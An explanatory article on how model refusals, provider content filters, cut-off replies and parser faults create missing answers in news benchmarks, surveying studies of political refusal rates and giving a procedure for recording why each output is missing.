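# Refusals on politically sensitive news and what they do to comparisons of language models

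## How a benchmark run ends up with missing answers

Benchmarks are standardized tests that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each question in a benchmark is called an item. The evaluator sends it to the model in a prompt, which also includes instructions on how to reply, and scores the reply using a set rule. The rule may be to compare letters for a multiple-choice item, or to have a second model grade a written summary. The evaluator then averages each model's scores and publishes them in a table, usually ranked from best to worst.

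An item in a news benchmark might pair a wire report with a question about what happened, or ask which of several claims the report supports. Often, some models don't have a usable answer for every item, though readers of the results table tend to assume they do. An item has a missing output when the evaluator has no usable answer for it, whatever the reason.

Suppose a benchmark has eighty news items about sport, business and the weather, and twenty harder ones about a disputed election and a war. Models A and B both get nearly all of the eighty right. Model A also answers the political items and gets half of them wrong, while model B declines all of them. If the evaluator averages only over the answers returned, B scores higher than A, even though there is no evidence of how well B reads political news. Counting B's refusals as errors would put A ahead, but B's score would then mix wrong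 answers with refusals.

### One news item on its way through a hosted model

Evaluators can run some models on their own machines, but many of the strongest are hosted models, which run on a company's servers. Outsiders reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An invented test item might contain a news report in which police fire on a crowd protesting a postponed election, eleven people die, and the president blames foreign agents. The model must pick which of four statements the report supports, and the correct reply is the letter B.

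Some answers are missing because a connection timed out or a server was overloaded. These transport failures have nothing to do with the content of the request, but they can account for many missing answers. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) tested 25 models on logic puzzles hidden in invented letters and receipts, and counted transport failures separately from filtered items. Kimi K3 lost 157 of its 600 items to transport failures and none to a filter.

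The company may next pass the prompt through an input filter before the model reads it. The filter uses classifiers, separate models trained to sort text by type of harm. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and others through its Azure cloud service, checks prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. If the prompt reaches a blocked grade, the evaluator gets no reply, just HTTP 400, the code a web server sends when it rejects a request. Google's *Safety settings* for the Gemini API describes the same outcome, with a short code such as "safety" or "blocklist" as the reason. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but users cannot switch off the protections against core harms such as endangering children.

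An input filter can reject a whole prompt over a small part of it. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had models play a guessing game over sets of up to 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs, all in one prompt. Two Chinese providers, Moonshot and Z.ai, rejected the largest prompts. The error message did not identify the offending passage in a request of about 126,000 tokens (word fragments). Potash had to repeatedly halve the set and resubmit it to find the three paragraphs that triggered Moonshot's filter. A news benchmark that packs many articles into one prompt runs the same risk, which grows with every article added.

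If our item gets through, a reasoning model generates intermediate text, its reasoning, before or between the parts of the visible answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company's API does not show these reasoning tokens but bills them as output and counts them toward the output limit. A model can therefore reach the limit before it has produced any visible text. The evaluator then pays for the call and receives a response with the status "incomplete". OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, but even that can be far too few. In Potash's game, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its highest reasoning setting used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens on a single call, out of a total budget of 64,000. Since OpenAI's models use more tokens on complex tasks than on simple ones, these cut-offs will probably be more common on harder items.

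The visible reply may itself contain no answer. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) sorted replies to political prompts into complete refusals, partial refusals, direct answers and failures (irrelevant or nonsensical text). Partial refusals are awkward to evaluate because whether they are usable can depend on the task. A model might decline to comment on the president's accusation and still pick statement B, which is a usable answer to a multiple-choice question. In a written summary, a model that hesitated in the same way could omit the fact being tested.

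An output filter then checks the finished text, or the text so far. On Azure, a reply that fails normally comes back empty, with "content_filter" as the reason for stopping, though Microsoft notes that longer replies occasionally return in part. When the service streams a reply, sending it piece by piece as the model writes, the evaluator may already have part of an answer when the filter stops it. Microsoft also lets requests through unfiltered if the filtering system is down or too slow, so the same report can pass at one time and fail at another.

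Each reply that arrives goes to a parser, a small program that looks for the answer in the text. The parser may find none, because the model wrote a paragraph instead of a letter. It may also find an answer that the model never gave. Potash's parser did not recognize the code Gemini used to mark a cut-off reply, and it read fragments of abandoned reasoning as moves in the game. The fault corrupted 96 calls across 33 of 68 games. At the largest set size, Gemini appeared to lose all eight games. After Potash found the fault and reran those games at a lower reasoning setting, Gemini won six. An error like this is harder to notice than an empty reply because it leaves no gap in the results file.

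An excluded run is a model's whole set of results on a benchmark, or on one condition within it, that the published comparison omits. This can happen when too few replies can be parsed. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), the researchers could parse output from the Chinese model Doubao on only 8 of 36 items in one group about China, and on 3 of 36 under a second framing. They called that cell unevaluable and left Doubao's row out of a pooled figure.

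The last step is scoring, where the treatment of missing answers can greatly change a model's result, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1 in Eisner's results. A filter stopped 585 of the model's 600 items, and one more failed in transport. On the 14 it answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Averaged over all 600 items, with missing answers counted as zero, its score was 0.023, the lowest of the 25 models. That average does not measure how well the model solves puzzles, and 14 puzzles are too few to rank it.

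### Refusals and provider blocks

Two of the losses along this path look alike to a casual user but have different causes. In a refusal, the model itself declines the task. Refusals come mainly from training, in which developers teach a model to turn down requests they consider harmful. A provider block happens when a filter outside the model stops the request or the reply. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that such filters act as a barrier but "don't directly influence the model's behavior".

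Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, built a classification on this difference. They used the replies of 14 models to requests for information on 2,371 political figures, and distinguished three types:

- An error refusal is an error message in place of any reply.
- A canned refusal is a preset denial, which they recognized by the same wording turning up again and again in reply to different questions.
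- A generated refusal is any other text in which the model declines.

Noels and colleagues assume that error and canned refusals come from moderation rules outside the model, and generated refusals from its training. Under the definitions above, the error and canned types are provider blocks, even though a canned message reaches the user as ordinary text. The assumption is reasonable but may not always hold, because training can also leave a model with a stock phrase. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident and Nobel laureate, DeepSeek's model replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question," and the wording alone doesn't show whether the reply came from a moderation rule or from training. Generated refusals can also vary between attempts, because a model picks its words partly at random. It may decline an item once and answer it the next time.

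Companies and researchers use the word "refusal" for more than one kind of event. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* applies it to three: a classifier that interrupts the reply, an error when the input fails a validation check, and a model that declines in ordinary text. Only the last is a refusal in the sense used here. An interruption by the classifier arrives with HTTP 200, the code for success, so an evaluator who counts only error codes will miss it. Eisner writes in his paper that Claude Opus 5 "refused" a set of puzzles, but his table lists them as filtered.

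The distinction between refusals and provider blocks matters because the model never receives a blocked prompt, so a block doesn't show how the model would have handled the item. This may not matter to someone choosing a service to summarize foreign news, since the summary is missing either way, but it should matter a good deal to someone who wants to know which model reads news best. The refusal rate, the share of items sent that ended in a refusal or a provider block, is therefore most useful when the evaluator also reports refusals and blocks separately. A ten percent rate made up entirely of blocks might disappear if another company hosted the model, while the same rate made up of the model's own refusals would be more likely to persist.

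### What makes a news item sensitive

For a benchmark, a news item is politically sensitive if its subject makes a refusal or a block more likely. The tone of the report matters less. The usual subjects are leaders, elections, protests and wars. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found refusals on content about Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and its categories of affected material include political discourse, press freedom and China's one-child policy. Yadav and colleagues started from prompts about protests in Hong Kong, Tibetan independence and the status of Taiwan.

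Other items are better described as ethically complex, because they contain graphic violence or seem to call for a judgment about who is to blame for a death. Ordinary reporting of this kind can conflict with a filter's written rules. By default, Microsoft blocks violent content graded medium or above, and its definition of medium includes references to genocide, known mass shootings and terrorist events "without endorsement or glorification". But Microsoft's table of definitions also lists media and history among the contexts in which terms related to violence count as safe. An evaluator cannot tell from these definitions whether the report of eleven protesters shot dead would pass, and has to send it to find out.

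Which text gets rejected also depends on who runs the filter. In Potash's experiment, Moonshot's filter rejected three paragraphs of plain encyclopedia prose. They described a class of frigates in Taiwan's navy, a Chinese intellectual purged in the 1950s, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities detained in 2019. Z.ai's filter also rejected the paragraph on Cheng. The four other providers in the study rejected none of the three.

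A passing mention of politics can also trigger a refusal. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on questions about company filings. The annual report of the fashion company Ralph Lauren triggered two providers' filters because it mentioned "Hong Kong protest business disruptions". Such cases were rare in that benchmark, where 18 refusals remained in 23,736 attempts, but news reports mention protests much more often than financial reports do.

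Removing sensitive details to avoid refusals changes what a news benchmark tests. The benchmark represents the news that people will give to a model, and the questions are frequently about those details. Without the president and the shooting, our item no longer has an accusation to identify. If the evaluator softens "police fired on the crowd" to "an incident took place", the model gets a vaguer text and a different reading task. Potash found that Z.ai's filter accepted the paragraph on Simon Cheng after one sentence was removed, but that sentence described his detention, which is central to why the case is known.

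Swapping a blocked item for a harmless one also has a drawback, because the models no longer all read the same material. Potash replaced the blocked paragraphs with unused ones, for the affected models only. That is sensible in a guessing game, where almost any paragraph will do. In a news benchmark, however, the replaced items would nearly always be the political ones, so the models with the strictest filters would be tested on the fewest political items.

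Even rewording a prompt can change which answers go missing. Eisner presented the same puzzles in prose and in formal notation, and filters blocked all 120 formal versions sent to Claude Opus 5 but let some of the prose versions through. Yadav and colleagues tested the effect of rewording by replacing explicit political prompts with a bland question about whether the model could discuss the topic, then measuring how refusals changed. An evaluator who tones down a news report makes a similar change, usually without a record of how the model would have responded to the original wording.

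## Which political material models refuse, and how often

Refusal rates for political material range from almost zero to more than 90 percent, depending mostly on what researchers asked the models to do. Some asked for a protest flyer, others for facts about a politician, and a few for only a label or a summary. Most news benchmarks consist of labeling or summarizing tasks, for which recent refusal rates are scarcest.

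### Requests to write about politics

The most detailed evidence on criticism of governments comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, put seven requests to ten commercial models from six companies. Two requests were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for text that justified violence or joked about it. The researchers made each request five times for each of four targets (a named leader, an office, an institution and the government in general) in ten places. Five places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

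All the requests were in English. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' content filters, so the refusals they counted should come from the models themselves. They collected 13,524 of a possible 14,000 replies and attributed the missing 476 to technical failures.

The models refused 34 percent of the flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. These averages conceal large differences between models, as the rates for eight of the ten show:

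| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Taiwan does not fit the division by law, because it protects free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent for the other permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent for Taiwan and 7.5 percent for the others. An evaluator who used a press-freedom ranking to predict which items models would refuse would overlook Taiwan. The dispute with Beijing may explain Taiwan's high rate, though the Board did not test this.

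Refusals also depended on which leader the request targeted. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. In one refusal to criticize Turkey's president, it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", which the Trump flyers contradict. The Board warns that the reasons models give do not reliably explain their behavior.

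Models refused requests for opinions 41 percent of the time for both legally permissive and legally restrictive places. That figure should be read with care because the Board counted a balanced answer without a clear yes or no as a refusal. Models refused the two requests about violence 94 percent of the time for permissive places and 92 percent for restrictive ones.

A model's refusal rate on one kind of writing poorly predicted its rate on another. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick but was among the models that most often withheld an opinion. Llama 4 Maverick almost never withheld an opinion but refused three in ten of the flyers and limericks about restrictive places.

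Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, found far fewer refusals in a much larger set of writing tasks. Ahead of Sweden's September 2026 election, they combined 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 kinds of text, including speeches, letters and opinion pieces. They asked for three versions of each text: neutral, in favor and against. Six models, prompted in Swedish between July 30 and August 12, returned 146,350 texts that were not blank. Of these, 1,301 (0.9 percent) were refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Mistral Large to 2.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

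The Swedish topics included contentious proposals such as deportation for minor offenses, life sentences for teenagers and a third legal gender. When asked to argue against a proposal, every model did so at least 97 percent of the time on average. The classification is a weakness because another language model sorted the replies and the planned human check was not yet complete. Still, the labels would have to be badly wrong to turn 0.9 percent into anything like the Board's figures. Blank replies were the larger loss. Of the 1,952 blank replies, 1,720 came from DeepSeek, and nearly all of those had reached the length limit.

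The two studies' results differ partly because they define refusal differently. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded a balanced text as a neutral answer, and OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Many of those texts would have counted as refusals under the Board's rule for opinions. The studies also used different kinds of prompts. The Swedish prompts were about policies in a democracy, while the Board asked for attacks on people and institutions, some for use at a protest. The Swedish figure is probably the better starting point for a benchmark of European domestic news. The Board's figures are more of a warning about items on the Thai monarchy or the Chinese leadership.

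### Models from China and questions about China

Developers in China have a legal reason to restrict political answers. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) describes rules that took effect in August 2023. They require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A company whose service could shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. The regulator counted 238 services that completed this filing in 2024.

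Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They normally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Most of the models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025.

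The Chinese models refused far less on 30 questions that Pan and Xu had judged less sensitive, which is evidence against the explanation that these models are less capable or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was the only one whose tested version came out before the rules took effect. This fits the view that regulation causes the refusals, but Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved it. ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low rate.

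The models' answers were not always useful. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. Replies like this are not counted as refusals, although the reader learns no more from them than from a refusal.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* isolated the effect of the country more cleanly. It took requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to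 official channels when the cities were Chinese. Four American models refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, so the setting affects American models too.

The Chinese models refused requests to organize people more often than requests that criticized the government. They refused 59.7 percent of requests to help mobilize others and 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed a view. Even when the requests supported the government, they refused 53.7 percent of those to mobilize others and 23.6 percent of those that only expressed a view. If the models treat news similarly, they might refuse a report on a patriotic rally more often than a column attacking economic policy.

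The effect of language is harder to predict. In Pan and Xu's test, every model prompted in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, though this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, switching to Chinese narrowed the gap between Chinese and foreign settings by about 42 percentage points. In Chinese, 23 percent of replies deflected, for instance by adding heavy qualifications instead of helping, compared with 2 percent in English. An evaluator who searches only for explicit refusals would miss most of these deflections.

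### Questions about politicians and current events

Refusal rates were lower when researchers asked only for facts about a person. Noels and colleagues prompted models with "Tell me about" and a politician's name, in up to six languages per model. Of 156,486 replies, 3.3 percent were refusals and another 8.8 percent were hallucinations, meaning here that the description did not match the person. Some refusals had little to do with politics. One was a Gemini reply that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, and others were replies that the model had no information about the person.

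How often several models refused depended on the politician's country. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia. Gemini, with its safety filters at their default setting, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Language again had no consistent effect. The two Russian models refused very often in Russian, Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic.

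Noels and colleagues also looked for selective omission, where a model answers but leaves out something important. They had no complete list of what each description should contain, so they relied on agreement between models. If at least 80 percent of the models that gave a valid description of a politician accused them of a certain crime, a description without that accusation counted as an omission. The same test covered human rights and development goals, and praise as well as accusations. GPT-4o left out a crime that met this threshold for 9 percent of 310 figures from one group of developed countries. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted details about them that models agreed on.

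The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, which is too few for firm conclusions. Models with high omission rates also tended to write shorter answers, so brevity may explain some omissions. Even so, the result matters for benchmarks that score written summaries, because a model can answer every item and still leave out the sensitive fact.

Tests of chatbots on current news are closer to a news benchmark, and some count non-responses separately. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asks popular chatbots about false stories in circulation. In August 2024 the chatbots gave no response to 31 percent of its prompts, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). In a June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) recorded 38 non-responses (11.5 percent) among 330 replies from 11 chatbots. By August 2025 the figure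 was zero. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent.

This drop may have come mainly from the chatbots starting to search the live web for current events, and had little to do with political caution. Many of the earlier non-responses may have come from models that had no information about that month's news. A benchmark that puts the article in the prompt removes that cause of missing answers.

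Public broadcasters also found very few refusals. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) brought together 22 broadcasters from 18 countries to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions in 14 languages for its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As puts the refusal rate at nearly zero, down from 3 percent in 2024. The size of that drop is uncertain because the EBU and BBC caution against comparing these results directly with the BBC's earlier study.

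Chinese chatbots are an exception to the trend. In August 2026, Lin and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* reported on a NewsGuard audit of pro-China false claims. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. Lin and Blachez attribute most of this gap to the Chinese chatbots declining to respond on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. If that explains more than half of the 29-point gap, the Chinese chatbots' non-response rate was at least 15 points higher than the Western ones'.

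Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots fail the pro-China misinformation test* reports that the Chinese chatbots declined to address a claim that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ChatGPT did answer a question about a very similar petition, saying that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

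NPR and NewsGuard ran that test in July 2026, with 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Six chatbots popular in the US debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. NPR sorted the replies into debunks, muddled answers and complete failures. It had no category for refusals, so the results don't include a refusal rate. The test also covered the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing's for fewer than half. The companies disclose little about when a summary appears, and outsiders cannot tell whether politics played any part in the missing ones.

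### Requests to label or summarize news

Some early commercial models refused to summarize the news. In *How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News Analysis*, the GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, describes trying to produce short country-by-country summaries of reporting on the war in Gaza. At first, major commercial models would not summarize anything about events in Gaza. OpenAI later relaxed its restrictions, but Google's chatbot, then called Bard, kept refusing questions about the war. GDELT attributed the refusals to safety measures that could not distinguish "creation" from "summarization", and so treated a newsroom condensing its own coverage like a propagandist writing something new.

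The GDELT Project had similar trouble with less contentious material. Its *Large-Token LLMs* reports that Google's PaLM model rejected the transcript of an ordinary ABC evening news broadcast under a wide range of prompts. Its *Experiments in Meme Tracking* describes hosted models that routinely refused to classify or summarize world news.

These accounts describe an earlier generation of models. Since then, Google has turned its adjustable filters off by default for newer Gemini models, and by August 2025 the rate of non-responses to news questions in NewsGuard's chatbot audits had fallen to zero. But answering a question about the news is a different task from summarizing a graphic report of an air strike, and current refusal rates for such summaries are hard to find. Repeating GDELT's Gaza experiment on today's models would be more informative than any of the chatbot audits.

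A second experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* provides the best recent evidence on labelling. The researchers gave the four Chinese models the requests about political activity again, this time in Chinese, and asked them only to label how far each one involved organizing people. DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 labelled every item under two different wordings, 432 calls each, without a single refusal. They correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilizing 95.2 percent of the time. In the main experiment, which was in English, the Chinese models had refused 42 percent of requests for help with anti-government criticism of this kind. An inability to tell criticism from organizing therefore cannot explain those refusals.

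The fourth model, Doubao, refused 62 of its 432 labelling calls. Almost all of these refusals were on items about organizing people in China, which it refused to label 84.7 percent of the time. It labelled all 24 of the matching items about organizing something non-political. The refusal rate for labelling across the four models is 3.6 percent, but nearly all of those refusals came from Doubao on the items about organizing people in China.

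Models also refused few texts in the company-filings benchmark and in Potash's guessing game. But none of these tasks used news articles, which contain far more political material than financial reports do.

### Predicting which items a model will refuse

The first thing to check about a refusal rate is the task it was measured on. Chinese models that refused most requests for help with political activity in China were mostly willing to label those same requests. An evaluator who applies a refusal rate from a study of flyers or opinions to a multiple-choice reading test will therefore probably overestimate the number of missing answers. Items that ask a model to take a side, such as on who was to blame for a death, are closer to the Board's opinion questions and may be refused more often.

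Country is the next factor, but its effect depends on the model. Items set in China are most at risk of refusal by Chinese models, and less so by some American ones. Items set in Taiwan are also at risk, as are those set in Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia with models that behave like Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Pro. Country made no difference to how often Grok 4 Fast refused to write the flyers and limericks.

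For a given country, models are more likely to refuse items about protests, petitions and rallies, or about a current leader or a well-known dissident. Much of the evidence comes from writing tasks, but Doubao's refusals on labelling tasks follow the same pattern. Language is the least dependable predictor because its effect varies by model, so an evaluator with a multilingual benchmark has to test each language separately.

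Refusals that cluster in this way can be easy to miss in an average. Suppose a news benchmark has 1,000 items, 30 of them about protests in China. A model that refuses 85 percent of those 30 and answers everything else has an overall refusal rate of only about 2.5 percent, even though it has answered just four or five of the items on Chinese protests.

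## Recording why an output is missing

An evaluator needs to know the cause of every missing output to find a cluster like this, because a count alone can suggest the wrong cause, such as cautious models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions call for web searches, file reading and other tool use. Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 ended without an answer, all of them from the three Claude models. A content filter accounted for only 15 of these, and a software fault accounted for 314. Anthropic's servers had started returning an error code that its own client software could not read, and a later request in the same run then failed. In the other 19 runs, the prompt or a PDF exceeded a size limit.

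Knowing the cause also changed one of the study's main findings. Starace compared scaffolds, the programs that let a model plan its work and use tools. When the runs with the software fault counted as wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 14 percentage points apart on the harder questions. Excluding those runs doubled the gap to 28 points.

### Error codes, stop codes and text

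Most missing outputs have one of five causes: a refusal, a provider block, a cut-off reply, an unparseable reply or a technical failure. An unparseable reply is a complete reply in which the model does not decline but the parser finds no answer. It helps to check for the causes in a fixed order, starting with the evidence that needs the least interpretation:

1. If the server returned an error or nothing at all, read the error message. A message about content policy indicates a provider block. A timeout, an overloaded server, an empty account or a malformed request is a technical failure.
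2. If a response arrived, read its stop code, a short label for why the model stopped writing. A filter code indicates a provider block. A length code indicates a cut-off reply, even if the text contains something that looks like an answer.
3. If the stop code is the normal one, run the parser. If it finds an answer, the output is not missing.
4. If the parser finds nothing, check whether the model declined the task. If it did, record a refusal, and if not, an unparseable reply.

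A person should review any reply with an unfamiliar stop code before anyone scores it. They should also review blank replies with a normal stop code, because a filter or a technical fault could have produced them.

The codes differ between providers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses*. For OpenAI's models, it uses documentation and test results from OpenAI's and Microsoft's services.

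| Event | Claude | Gemini | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the prompt | An error in place of a reply | "promptFeedback" gives a reason, and there is no "candidates" field | On Azure, HTTP 400 with a message about content management |
| Filter blocks the reply | "refusal", or an error about content filtering | A candidate with no content and a "finishReason" such as "SAFETY" | On Azure, "content_filter" |
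| Reply reaches a length limit | "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded" | "MAX_TOKENS" | "length", or the status "incomplete" |
| Model declines in its own words | Usually "end_turn", the normal code | Usually "STOP", the normal code | Usually "stop", the normal code |

Anthropic's "refusal" code means that a classifier interrupted the response, which makes it a provider block. The code is easy to misread because Anthropic describes it as Claude having declined to respond, while the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, attributes it to the classifier. An evaluator who counted only this code would record blocks as refusals and miss the replies in which Claude itself declined.

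A block can also affect the items that come after it. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue if a developer continues the conversation after such a block without resetting it. If an evaluator sends several news items in one conversation, a blocked report on a massacre could lead to a refusal on the football results that follow. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids this.

Google Cloud reports blocked Gemini prompts and blocked Gemini replies in different fields. The difference is worth recording because a blocked reply means the model received the item and wrote something. Both are easy to miss in a count of errors. A blocked request returns HTTP 200, with the reason inside the response, according to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

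An output may be missing for a reason unrelated to politics. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, the documentation of an independent client library, lists a Gemini code called "recitation" for replies blocked over copyright. A summary that repeats long passages of a well-known article might trigger that code whatever the article's subject. Google Cloud also lists "OTHER" as a reason for blocking, which shows that a block occurred but not why.

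HTTP 400 is also ambiguous. Azure returns it for a blocked prompt, as Moonshot and Z.ai did in Potash's experiment. Moonshot's message called the request "high risk", while Z.ai's gave the code 1301 and described the content as potentially unsafe or sensitive. But providers also return HTTP 400 for a setting that a model does not support, and Starace's software fault produced HTTP 400 too. The evaluator therefore has to save the message as well as the status code. Even then, a company that resells access to a model may hide that a filter acted.

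Some researchers deliberately combine blocks and refusals. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) compared models' stated safety rules with how they handled harmful requests, and counted prompts blocked by Azure as refusals. Mittal also flagged the records where the filter had acted, so anyone with the data can separate blocks from refusals.

### Cut-off replies scored as moves

The spelling of a stop code caused the fault that spoiled Potash's Gemini results. In the guessing game, one copy of a model sees all the paragraphs and must identify which one a second copy holds. It must ask exactly log₂ N yes-or-no questions about N paragraphs, or ten for 1,024. Ten are enough only if each one halves the remaining candidates, so a single bad question or answer can lose the game. Six models played 68 games each.

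Potash's software checked for cut-off replies by looking for "max_tokens", Anthropic's spelling. Gemini's code is "MAX_TOKENS", in capitals, so the check never recognized a cut-off Gemini reply. The software then played fragments of reasoning as moves, including "How many of those are there?", which has no yes-or-no answer. It also took the numbers 30 and 959 from two other cut-off replies and entered them as Gemini's final guesses.

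Readers could easily have taken the resulting score of 0 out of 8 in the largest games as a sign that Gemini handles long texts poorly. The corrected figure, 6 out of 8, comes from new games at a medium reasoning setting instead of the original high one. Raising the output limit would not have fixed the games at the high setting, because Gemini's reasoning expanded to fill whatever space it had. Gemini's true score at that setting therefore remains unknown.

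Gemini came second in the final table, with 55 wins. With eight losses in the largest games, it would have had 49 wins and tied for third. The discarded games cost about $47, and the published games cost $363.

Potash's revised check accepts every known spelling in capitals or lower case, and warns about any code it does not recognize. That warning is less useful with some client software. *StopReason*, the documentation of a library for calling Claude from the programming language Rust, says the library changes any unknown code to "Other" and does not keep the original. The library's list lacks "model_context_window_exceeded", which is in Anthropic's current table, so a reply cut off for that reason would be reported only as "Other".

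The safest remedy is to store each response exactly as it arrived. Potash's result files contain the raw text, the reasoning, the token counts, the settings actually used and the model name the provider returned. Starace's logs did not include the model's unfinished reasoning, so he could not tell what had triggered the content filter.

### Finding three paragraphs among 1,024

When a provider blocks a long prompt, it may also be unclear which passage caused the block. Z.ai rejected every prompt with 1,024 paragraphs, and Moonshot rejected prompts with 512 and 1,024. Both companies accepted smaller sets.

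Potash repeatedly split the set in half and kept a half that the filter rejected, so ten steps could reduce 1,024 paragraphs to one. Potash then removed that paragraph and searched again in case the filter rejected others. The search on Moonshot took 105 calls. It cost little because the provider did not charge for rejected requests and an accepted request could stop after a few tokens.

Halving each of three paragraphs ten times takes only thirty steps, but the search needed more calls, partly because Potash repeated requests that passed. Moonshot's filter had blocked ten identical requests in a row after earlier letting the same prompt through twice. Potash therefore counted a prompt as blocked after one block, but as passed only after three passes in a row. A single false pass would have sent the search into the wrong half, where there might be nothing to find.

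Even three passes in a row may be weak evidence. One of Moonshot's eight largest games finished normally before any paragraph had been removed. The model receives the whole set for each of its ten questions and for its final guess, so the filter must have passed that set eleven times. This would have been extremely unlikely if the filter blocked most requests and each outcome was independent. More probably, the filter behaved differently at different times or on different servers. If so, passes on separate days would be better evidence than three in the same minute.

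The search finds the blocked paragraph but not necessarily the reason for the block. To get one paragraph past Z.ai's filter, Potash removed a sentence about Simon Cheng's detention. That sentence also mentioned an accusation, which Cheng denies, that he solicited prostitutes, so the filter may have reacted to the sexual phrase. Potash did not test the two parts of the sentence separately, which would have helped show which one triggered the block. The paragraphs on the Taiwanese frigates and the purged intellectual have no such alternative explanation.

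Potash replaced three paragraphs in Kimi K3's largest set and one in GLM-5.3's. These replacements are very unlikely to have affected the scores, because the number of paragraphs and questions stayed the same and the models did not have to identify any of the replaced paragraphs. Potash also recorded each change in the results of the affected games.

### Retries

Repeating a request after a timeout is uncontroversial, because the request ended before the model could answer. It is harder to decide whether to retry after a block or refusal, because a retry can turn the missing output into an answer and so change the result.

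In the GAIA study, Starace's software reran attempts that had ended in an error, including those blocked by the content filter, but never those that had produced a wrong answer. The filter blocked 21 attempts, some more than once. On a later run, four of the 21 finished normally and two ended in a different error, while the other 15 stayed blocked.

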